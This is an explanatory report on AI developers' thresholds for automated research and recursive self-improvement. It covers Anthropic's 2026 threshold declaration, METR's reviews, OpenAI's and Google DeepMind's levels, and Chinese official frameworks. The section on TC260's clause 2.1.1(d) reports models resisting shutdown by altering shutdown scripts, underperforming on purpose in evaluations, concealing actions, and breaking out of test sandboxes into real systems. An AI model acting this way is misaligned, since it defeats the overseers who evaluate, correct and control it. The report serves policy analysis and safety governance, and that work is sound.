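Anthropic can now reach its threshold on automated research in two ways (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress becomes twice as fast, which the policy defines as two years of baseline progress in one year.

The details of the second part matter, because each of them closes off an easy misreading:

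- Twice the progress is different from twice the productivity. If engineers write code twice as fast but wait as long as before for chips to run their experiments, their productivity on one task has doubled while progress may hardly have changed.
- Anthropic compares the pace with two baselines: what it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. An unusually good year before AI began to contribute therefore can't make the baseline look too low.
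- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Extra staff and computing power don't count towards that part.
- The trend must look likely to produce even more acceleration if it continues. A one-off jump would not be enough.

Anthropic can also meet the threshold before the doubling happens, because under its policy the company need only "observe or expect" it. OpenAI's lagging indicator has no such provision.

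Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic has to monitor and test more, but its policy doesn't require a halt. The company plans to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for threats from people and AI systems inside the company. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment, including adversarial tests and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will then describe its progress in risk reports, with external review.

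These duties suit a threshold that applies to the company's research as a whole. Anthropic can't get back below it by withholding one dangerous model, since the speed-up comes from the combined work of its staff and models.

### Anthropic's declaration

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, apparently the first large Western developer to do so. The declaration appeared in an unusual place, an amendment to the prospectus for its planned public share sale. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and that it had not relied on what it had observed from current models.

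In October Anthropic had warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened once, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. The amendment eight days later removed a line stating that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Yet in the safety report for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

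Outside evidence had been moving the same way. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the relevant section with access to an unredacted copy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

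According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

Outsiders cannot fully check whether a developer has reached its threshold. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish is a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He defended the redactions by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would help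 other developers go faster, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. That is a serious reason, but Anthropic can declare the threshold met based on forecasts it keeps private, so outsiders cannot tell an early and careful declaration from a late one.

The immediate consequences were modest. Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, attributes the delay to higher safety and security standards that Anthropic had chosen to adopt. The threshold did not require the delay.

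### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, had two for machine-learning research. A model reached the acceleration level once Google had used it to speed up AI development and progress was substantially faster than its historical rate. It reached the automation level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that tries to improve AI, at about the same cost.

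These correspond roughly to Anthropic's two tests but are less precisely defined. "Substantially" has no number attached, so a speed-up of one and a half times might or might not count. "Any team" could mean every team, which would make this level nearly as demanding as Anthropic's test of replacing the whole research staff. It could also mean at least one team, in which case replacing one small group would be enough.

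Google DeepMind runs tests that should give a warning before a model reaches a capability level that calls for extra safeguards, and Google's own governance bodies review the response. When a model reaches such a level, the company prepares a safety case before releasing it. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that reach the advanced levels for machine-learning research. Covering internal use matters more for automated research than for weapons or cyberattacks, because a company can speed up its own research without releasing anything.

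Version 3.0 had a separate, more exploratory set of misalignment levels for models that might secretly undermine human control. Version 3.1, from April 2026, merged these with the machine-learning research levels. There is a good argument for joining them, since a model that does much of a laboratory's research also has the best opportunity to interfere with its successor. The danger is that a company may treat the speed of research as harmless so long as its models behave as intended.

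### How much progress passes before a threshold takes effect

OpenAI hasn't defined "several months". At five times the normal pace, three months would bring fifteen months of ordinary progress before the lagging indicator is complete, and six months would bring thirty. In OpenAI's example of four weeks per generation, six months would be enough for six new generations of model.

If Anthropic waits to observe a full year at twice the old pace before treating its threshold as reached, 24 months of progress will have passed, not much less than the thirty under a fivefold threshold. The larger difference is in the progress made before the counting starts, because a laboratory that speeds up gradually passes through two, three and four times its old pace before it reaches five.

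The earlier example of a company that builds a model in ten months and then spends two months deciding whether to continue shows how much this adds. Each model halves the work on the next one, while the time for human decisions stays the same. Suppose that the first twelve-month cycle is the normal pace and that "several months" means six:

| Threshold | Month in which the company meets it | Models finished by then |
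|---|---|---|
| Twofold pace, by expectation | 12 | 1 |
| Twofold pace, by observation | 24 | 3 |
| Fivefold pace, for six months | 35 | 7 |

With good forecasts, the company can see in month 12 that its next two models will take 7 and 4.5 months. Two models in less than a year is twice the normal pace, so it meets the threshold immediately. If it waits until those models are finished, it meets the threshold after its third model. The sixth model is the first to take no more than 2.4 months, a fifth of the normal cycle. After six months at this pace, the company has finished seven models, or seven years of ordinary progress in under three years.

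If the human decisions are removed from the example, the normal cycle is ten months, and the fourth model is the first to arrive in less than a fifth of that time. Work on it begins halfway through month 18, and every later model arrives before month 20. The fivefold pace therefore never lasts the several months that OpenAI's lagging indicator requires, so the indicator would not apply until far too late. No real laboratory could move that fast, but a rule that requires months of waiting works worst when progress is fastest.

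### Objections to OpenAI's Critical level

Critics argue that the halt would come too late. OpenAI's leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, is supposed to prevent this, because such an agent should exist before the fivefold pace has lasted for months. Critics answer that this indicator is late too, since by the time a model is better at research than the best people, it might already have done much of the research that the halt was meant to control.

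OpenAI's High threshold is reached before Critical, but it requires few safeguards beyond security. The gap between the two levels is a weakness that OpenAI could fix when it rewrites the framework, for example by requiring a safety case once progress reaches twice the 2024 pace.

A high threshold does make it easier to tell whether a company has crossed it. METR had months of access to Anthropic's internal data, and its estimate of the acceleration still ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 times. The twofold line falls inside that range, so METR could not be sure which side Anthropic was on. OpenAI's fivefold line is far above it. A company that has to stop all development would reasonably want to know that the acceleration was real. OpenAI's line provides that certainty but takes effect late, a tradeoff that would be better if the early level required more.

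Critics also complain that nobody could measure whether the line had been crossed. OpenAI hasn't specified how to decide that two models are a generation apart, or how to recognise a superhuman research scientist. This is in tension with its own criteria, under which a category qualifies for the framework only if the company can build or adopt tests that closely track the danger. Critics have proposed halting instead once a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by an independent body. That threshold would be much clearer, though somebody would have to build and grade tasks of that length.

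OpenAI has not answered these points directly, but its documents contain a partial reply. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and Europe, OpenAI bases threshold decisions on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It adds that it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out. This practice protects against poor tests. Fixed tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI dropped two of its measures of self-improvement in 2026 because models were nearing the top score on one and the other contained problems that models could not solve under test conditions. Developers probably cannot avoid relying on judgement, so it matters more who makes the decision.

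The critics' strongest argument is that OpenAI judges itself. For Astra, it brought in outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity, but the five self-improvement tests in the same report were its own. METR's work at Anthropic shows the value of outside review, since METR concluded that the public risk report understated the acceleration. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group and also has a large commercial interest in continuing.

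The framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than that developer, and judge that the overall risk had not risen meaningfully. It would decide for itself whether it had met these conditions. OpenAI included this clause, and Anthropic gave up its pledge, because neither company is willing to promise that it will stop while its rivals continue.

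### Rules that the companies don't write

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to an outside rule. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. One of its four main risks is loss of control, and it lists self-improvement and models "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" among the possible sources. The Code sets no threshold for either. Signatories set their own levels of risk and may go on developing a model only if they judge the risk acceptable.

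OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the Code, narrows the wording. The passage on loss of control mentions self-improvement and "autonomous self-improvement" but not the creation of other models. The three tiers don't include a measure of speed either. At the top tier, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can hide its actions well enough that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has reduced that risk. The document mainly covers released models, and applies to internal use only in some cases, such as when a model might get around oversight.

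Both OpenAI and Anthropic now want firmer rules. Amodei's essay of 30 November proposed a law that would limit recursive self-improvement, require independent testing, and let regulators block training and internal use as well as commercial release. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed a series of capability thresholds that a developer could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The criteria for passing the first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor the model.

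OpenAI favours setting these thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other evaluations. As a start, it published its own models' scores over time. A public series like this could show whether progress was speeding up, which the 2025 framework has no agreed way to measure. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The scores also come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

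## What do Chinese official documents say about self-improvement and self-awareness?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set their own thresholds and decide when a model has reached one. In China, the fullest official account of the same dangers comes from TC260, a standards committee guided by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, each time changing what it writes about AI escaping human control.

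The word *anquan* in the framework's Chinese title can mean either safety or security. This helps explain why a single TC260 document covers chatbots that invent facts, foreign export controls on chips, and threats to human survival.

### From a possible future to a present trend

TC260 raised the prospect of algorithms improving themselves in a 2019 white paper on AI security standards, before it published its frameworks. Its 2024 description of how people might lose control of AI did not include self-improvement.

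TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 was released on 9 September 2024. According to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, TC260 wrote it to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had proposed the year before. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that TC260 could not rule out (*bu paichu*, "not exclude") that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself (*ziwo fuzhi*, "self-copying"), develop self-awareness (*ziwo yishi*) and seek external power. It might then compete with people for control.

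Nothing in this sequence makes the system more capable. A thousand copies of a model can do more work than one, but each copy is no better than the original. The scientists who met in Beijing six months earlier had put copying and improvement in one red line and power seeking in another. TC260's list includes copying and power seeking but not improvement.

Framework 2.0, from September 2025, partly filled the gap by adding a step before the others, in which AI might undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" (English wording quoted in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*, 2026). TC260 did not give a cause for the leap. It could come from an AI system's work on its successor, or from people training a much larger model or finding a better method. To prevent the leap, a government would need to know which of these was the cause.

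Version 2.0 still lists self-awareness between copying and power seeking, according to the passage quoted in Mint. The Straits Times leaves the term out of its summary, so English-language readers could easily think TC260 had dropped it.

TC260 also added a governance principle to 2.0, *kexin yingyong, fangfan shikong* ("trustworthy application, guarding against loss of control"). An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, and mentioned a scenario of AI "breaking loose".

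Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. The official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the CAC among the drafters. The sentence on self-improvement, in the preface of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), states in close translation that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend (*zi jiasu taishi*), in which models and algorithms learn and optimise autonomously and improve themselves recursively (*ziwo digui tisheng*, "self-recursive raising").

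| Version | Main new term | Literal translation | How TC260 presents the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | *ziwo yishi* | self-awareness | Something the future might bring |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | *fangfan shikong* | guarding against loss of control | Something that might follow a sudden leap in intelligence |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | *ziwo digui tisheng* | self-recursive improvement | A trend that has already appeared |

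### How much the preface claims

TC260's claim that the trend has already appeared looks bolder than anything the Western developers had written by then. OpenAI, for example, maintains that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening today. The two statements are compatible because TC260's wording does not require full autonomy. It fits looser definitions of recursive self-improvement, under which people may still direct the research.

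The terms in the sentence also vary in strength. "Learn and optimise autonomously" could describe almost any model in training, since training algorithms adjust a model's weights without a person choosing each change. "Recursive" is stronger, because the result of one round has to feed into the next. "Self-accelerating" is the strongest, as it implies that AI is making the rounds faster. TC260 gives no measurement of this. Two months later, METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic, which gives the claim some support, though only for one American company.

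The preface's next question, about the speed and direction of technical change, matches fairly well the two fears of progress too fast to oversee and change that nobody authorised. The scientists' Beijing rule would allow very fast progress as long as people approved the work and helped with it. TC260's question would still apply, because a manager who signs each approval may not know where the company will be in a year.

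In Chinese, the call for "attention and vigilance" (*guanzhu he jingti*) has no subject. TC260 does not specify whether developers, regulators or scientists should be vigilant, or what they should do if they notice something. It is more careful elsewhere in the framework, where one principle calls for separate responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users.

### Where self-improvement falls in TC260's categories

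TC260 sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks (*neisheng*, "born within") come from defects in models, data and computing equipment. Application risks come from using AI badly or maliciously. Derivative risks (*yansheng*) are AI's wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. TC260 puts the possibility that AI escapes human control in this class. The official English version translates *yansheng* as "secondary" in one chapter title and "derivative" in another.

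The framework matches countermeasures to the level of risk. Its principles base that level on the system's intelligence, the setting in which people use it, and how widely they use it. According to OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, version 3.0 has five levels, which each industry then works out in more detail.

These dimensions suit products better than laboratories. A company's research agent used by only twelve engineers in an ordinary office would score low on scale of use and setting, so only its level of intelligence could earn it a high grade. A much weaker medical chatbot with millions of users would score high on both. None of the three dimensions captures how fast a research agent is speeding up work on its successor, which Western developers treat as one of the main things to measure.

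The officials and experts who presented the framework to the public did not point to a countermeasure written specifically for self-improvement, which would belong with the technical measures against derivative risks or in TC260's guidelines for model developers. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre named the gaps that worried him in current compliance work. He wanted regular tests of training data for contamination, of open-source components for back doors and of the strength of models' safety guardrails, as well as better handling of risks that overlap with data protection. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Regulators could extend such a system to automated research, but neither Wang nor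 Li proposed this.

Parts of the self-improvement loop appear elsewhere in TC260's list, but as different risks. An AI system that writes training data for its successor is producing synthetic data. TC260 counts defective synthetic data as an inherent risk, because training on unscreened generated text can make a model lose rare information, accumulate errors and even get worse. It lists an agent's memory, another means of self-improvement, among the application risks, but its concern is that memories could be distorted, contaminated or stolen.

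The preface is about loops that might make AI better too quickly, while the list of risks is about loops that make it worse. These concerns are compatible because the outcome depends on how well the laboratory filters the data. A developer that follows TC260's technical advice and screens its synthetic data properly will avoid the degradation, but it will also have a better loop, which brings it closer to the danger in the preface.

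### Models that act without authorisation

The most concrete passage in 3.0 on loss of control is section 2.1.1(d), "behaviour deviating from expectations" (*xingwei pianli yuqi*). TC260 writes that a model pursuing a task or goal may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. It says the model may even deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

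A box beside the clause gives three examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models kept working after users told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script to do so. Others detected that they were in an evaluation and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Models also exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and entered real systems.

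TC260 doesn't name the models, but the last example closely resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. Chinese models have had similar incidents. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing developer Moonshot, bypassed a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

The clause does not mention models that improve themselves or train successors, but it would cover a model that did so in secret, because the model would need computing power and access that nobody had granted it. The offence would be taking those resources, not the improvement itself. If the company had already given the model the resources, as companies do when they use agents for research, the clause might not apply.

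TC260 lists this clause among the inherent risks, a few lines below the tendency of models to make things up, so it treats a model that resists shutdown as having a technical defect that the developer should find and repair. It puts escape from human control in a separate class, with the effects on society. Engineers can work on a defect today, whereas a sentence about AI competing with humanity gives them no specific task. The disadvantage is that a company could fix each defect as it appeared without asking whether the defects were becoming more serious.

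TC260 warns that the behaviour in these examples challenges the validity of safety evaluations. If a model can hide its abilities in a test, a company may wrongly conclude that the model is below a threshold on automated research.

### What "self-awareness" and "loss of control" seem to mean

*Ziwo yishi* is the ordinary Chinese term for a person's awareness of themselves. *Yishi* alone means consciousness, so a translator could write either "self-awareness" or "self-consciousness". The clause that mentions the term in the first two frameworks doesn't define it and could mean two quite different things.

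The drafters may have meant consciousness, in which an AI system has experiences and knows itself as the one having them. Or they may have meant something more practical, a system that distinguishes itself from its operators and pursues its own aims. A system could meet either description without the other. A conscious machine might willingly follow instructions, and a machine without any experience could still gather computing power because more of it helps with nearly every task.

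The practical meaning of "self-awareness" fits the clause better. The term comes just before seeking power and competing with people, so it seems to be there to supply a motive. A system that obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power is alarming whether or not it is aware of anything. The drafters are also concerned with what AI might do to people. If they had thought seriously about AI having experiences, they might have mentioned how people ought to treat it, but the passage does not.

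Some Chinese commentators use the term in a richer sense. Yi Zeng, who signed the Beijing red lines and later criticised them, told People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, that superintelligence may have *ziwo yishi* (self-awareness), and so values instilled from outside might not hold. He doubts that the main current way of shaping a model's behaviour, rewarding answers that people approve of, will work on superintelligence. He thinks it would be safer if such a system developed moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. TC260 treats self-awareness as a step towards rivalry with people, but Zeng thinks it could also be the basis of a conscience, which is closer to what philosophers mean by consciousness.

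Other commentators on Framework 2.0 do not discuss machine self-awareness. China Daily (2025) summarised a commentary that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote for the CAC's website. He described a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to ensuring that technology remains under human control. He said the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

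The difference would matter if a government turned the clause into a rule. Evaluators already test whether models take resources that nobody offered them. But there is no accepted test for consciousness, so a ban on AI that is self-aware in that sense could not be enforced, and a developer could comply by denying that its model was aware.

Version 3.0 of TC260's framework describes misbehaving models without using the term "self-awareness", which does not appear in the preface, the principles or the chapter on inherent risks. This is weak evidence that TC260 has dropped the term, because the framework covers AI escaping human control under derivative risks. In the section on cyberattacks, TC260 writes that an agent pursuing a legitimate task may spontaneously form an intention to attack (*gongji yitu*) and carry out the attack itself. "Intention" here seems to mean a plan that nobody gave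 the agent. Investigators could look for such a plan in the agent's records, which makes the newer language easier to test.

The meaning of *shikong* (loss of control) is also less settled than official documents make it seem. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese literature has no definition of the term as applied to AI. In the glossary, the term can mean either that a thing stops operating according to set rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it.

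An AI system can break its rules while people keep control of it, as when a customer-service agent starts giving refunds to everyone and its owner switches it off. But if a laboratory's AI systems follow every instruction and progress becomes too fast for anyone to follow, people may have lost control even though no system has broken a rule. The glossary supports counting this second case as loss of control, because it says control requires a clear and accurate assessment of the thing and the ability to correct the process. People who can no longer assess what they are approving would not meet that requirement. A Chinese official who promises to prevent *shikong* (loss of control) may mean either case, and the rules for preventing them would have little in common.

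### Guidance, a policy on agents and a planned standard

None of the three frameworks is a law. Hangzhou Net's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) carries a state television interview in which Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law discussed why companies would follow voluntary guidance. He called the framework a *biaochi*, or measuring rod, that regulators can use when they supervise companies. He also thinks companies will follow it to win customers' trust. Companies don't have to comply with the first version, although AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as "enacted" and as applying mainly to the private sector.

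The framework's influence comes partly from what other bodies build on it. According to OhmyNews, it feeds into national standards, then industry rules, and finally how companies grade their own systems. A single sentence in a preface is unlikely to have much effect on the later stages, since each needs something that people can apply. China has no general AI law that could bypass these stages, though Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that the country was speeding up research into broader legislation.

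Xi Jinping's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 has far more political weight, though it imposes no specific duty on a developer. The Straits Times reports that he asked the authorities to pay close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks, and insisted that AI should "always remain under human control". TC260 uses the terms intrinsic and derivative for two of its three classes of risk, and the fifth principle in 3.0 ends with almost the same words about human control. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 already contained this formula, but Xi's speech added the authority of the country's leader, which gives officials a reason to show that they are doing something about control.

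The policy on AI agents, which the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued together in May 2026, is more specific. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, it identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers have to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. They should also protect agents against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system weaknesses. Users should know about the decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say.

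The last requirement comes closest to the scientists' condition of human approval. In an AI laboratory, the user would be the engineer or manager who set the agent to work. Suppose the agent starts training a successor overnight. This breaks the policy if keeping the final say means giving permission beforehand, but not if it means being able to reverse a decision, because the user can stop the run in the morning. The looser reading works for booking a hotel, but with a research agent that makes hundreds of decisions a night, the user would only find out afterwards which ones mattered.

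The policy also gives this authority to the agent's user. The scientists' rule has the same gap, because a user who wants a faster loop can approve it.

Appendix 2 of 3.0 goes into more detail, though only as guidance. According to OhmyNews, it recommends that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a person approve high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. These retirement steps would help against an agent that had left copies of itself running. The approval step could also apply to automated research, if a company classed training a new model as a high-risk operation.

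China's standard for agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, is technical guidance, as the prefix GB/Z indicates. China is now preparing a mandatory standard on agent safety, which would be legally binding, unlike the framework and the identity guidance. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told reporters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Its relevance to self-improvement will depend on whether it covers the agents that developers use on their own models or only those sold to the public. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety limits and attack real production systems.

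### Real concern or boilerplate

These statements can easily be read as boilerplate. TC260's principles call promoting innovation and development the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*), and the warning about self-improvement is one sentence in a document that runs to more than 40 pages in Chinese. The list of risks also includes information cocoons, in which people see only what already suits them, cognitive warfare, and obstacles to carbon neutrality. TC260 classes foreign export controls as an inherent security risk of AI. OhmyNews concludes that Washington fears technology escaping from people, while Beijing fears it escaping from the order of state and society.

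Statements by Chinese officials and newspapers that same week support this reading. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, *China Daily* described the American proposals as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and the *Global Times* saw a "Cold War playbook". The foreign ministry did cite 3.0 the next day as evidence of China's efforts to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). A sceptic would answer that such sentences are written to be cited this way. An expert quoted in *China Daily* had presented 2.0 similarly, as a way to align with international norms.

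Chinese researchers don't seem to have taken TC260's preface as a reason to stop. Three days after its release, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where Wang Yingchun works, published a five-stage road map towards AI that improves itself without people. The preface does not forbid such a plan, and CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* reports that the researchers called for strict safeguards, including verified test environments.

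The case that the concern is sincere is stronger than these facts suggest. Boilerplate tends to stay the same from one edition to the next because officials copy it. TC260 has rewritten its passage on loss of control twice in two years, each time describing the danger as closer. It also changed its evidence from a scenario that sounded like science fiction to three kinds of incident that engineers could recognise. If the committee had wanted only a respectable sentence for foreign readers, it could have kept the one from 2024.

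The breadth of the list is weak support for the sceptics, since a standards committee has to cover every risk that companies and regulators might meet. Chinese officials who are hostile to American calls for a slowdown may still believe in the danger, but suspect that a slowdown would leave China permanently behind. The danger may also look less urgent from China. Mint reports that researchers there say they still trail American laboratories by months or more, and that some engineers see an existential threat as a distant concern. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told the newspaper that people at American laboratories, where progress is faster, may be seeing more dangerous things. Tse says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

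A fairer test of sincerity is whether a warning leads to a duty, and TC260's two worries differ on this test. Unauthorised action by agents has led to a joint policy from three government bodies, detailed guidance on permissions and approval, and a mandatory standard in preparation, so officials appear to be acting on that concern. The worry about speed has so far led only to a call for attention. Chinese officials may take it just as seriously and not know what to do about it. But a government that wants to catch up has an obvious reason to restrain unauthorised action first, because it is bad for business as well as dangerous, while a limit on speed would make catching up harder.

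Official language on speed has become stronger since the framework came out. In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an intelligence explosion (*zhineng baofa*) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also understand *zhineng baofa* as an "intelligence burst", which could mean little more than a period of very rapid progress.

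## Do Chinese developers have thresholds of their own?

TC260 has warned about self-improvement without setting a limit on it. The nearest Chinese counterpart to the Western thresholds comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. They published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. The framework has red lines, early warnings and consequences, and it includes uncontrolled AI research among the risks it covers. But the two organisations cannot impose it on DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other company, and the companies' own promises are much vaguer.

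### How the Shanghai framework draws its lines

A red line in the framework is an outcome that the drafters consider unacceptable. A yellow line is an early warning, a specific scenario that could lead to such an outcome. To classify a model, evaluators ask where it operates, who or what could cause harm through it, and what it can do. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the first evaluation report, uses this method to sort models into three zones. Developers can deploy a green model routinely if they keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers must suspend "development and/or deployment" of a red model until they have reduced the risk.

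The scientists' Beijing rule leaves open whether "be able to" refers to a system's skill or its access. The Shanghai method helps here because it also considers where a model operates, so both count. A strong research model on an isolated computer with few chips might be green, but the same model might become yellow once its developer lets it start training runs on a large cluster. The drawback is that developers have to reassess a model every time its surroundings change.

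These red lines work more like capability thresholds, because a developer whose model crosses one can continue after reducing the risk, much as OpenAI could after reaching its Critical level. The words "and/or" also leave a large gap for automated research, since a company could suspend a model's release but keep using it internally.

The lab also has a principle about pace, called the AI-45° Law, which holds that capability and safety should advance together, along the diagonal of a graph with one on each axis. Development can go at any speed as long as safety keeps up. In the lab's own results, however, newer models tended to have lower safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion between AI systems.

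### What the evaluators tested

For the first report, the lab tested 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba. The others came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The lab included none from Z.ai, Moonshot or MiniMax. It used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini, which were smaller than the strongest models those companies then offered.

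The lab looked at seven risks, and none of the 18 models crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research. But some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for copying themselves or for deception, and most models reached it for persuasion. The lab could not rule out that most were also in that zone for biological and chemical risks.

How reassuring the result for AI research is depends on what the lab meant by "AI research". Its summary of the experiments describes the danger as a model that appears to share its developers' aims during development but "secretly optimize[s] for a different objective". This is a test for hidden goals, whereas OpenAI's self-improvement tests measure skill.

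OpenAI's tests would flag an honest model that can train a better successor in a week, but miss a model that is a poor engineer and secretly pursues its own goal. The Shanghai test, as the lab describes it, would do the opposite. The lab's result therefore bears on the fear of unauthorised changes, but provides very little evidence about whether progress will become too fast to oversee.

By February 2026, Shanghai AI Lab had changed its approach. Version 1.5 of its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), still includes uncontrolled AI research among its five risks, but focuses on the "mis-evolution" of agents that expand their own memory and tools. This is much closer to self-improvement in the ordinary sense, because the system changes itself while in use. The lab also tested ways to reduce the risks, which the Western thresholds tend to leave until a model approaches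 them. However, "mis-evolution" suggests change for the worse, so an agent that kept getting better at research without misbehaving would seem to pass.

Concordia AI separately runs a monitor that tracks models from many developers. It has one index each for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and none for automated research. In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia found that the highest loss-of-control score had risen by 50% in a year, more than in any of the other three categories. Scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, announced in August 2026 that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia has no power to make developers respond to its findings.

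### What the companies have signed

Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was among the first sixteen companies to sign the commitments that the British and South Korean governments secured for the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. According to The Hindu, the signatories pledged to publish safety frameworks on how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models.

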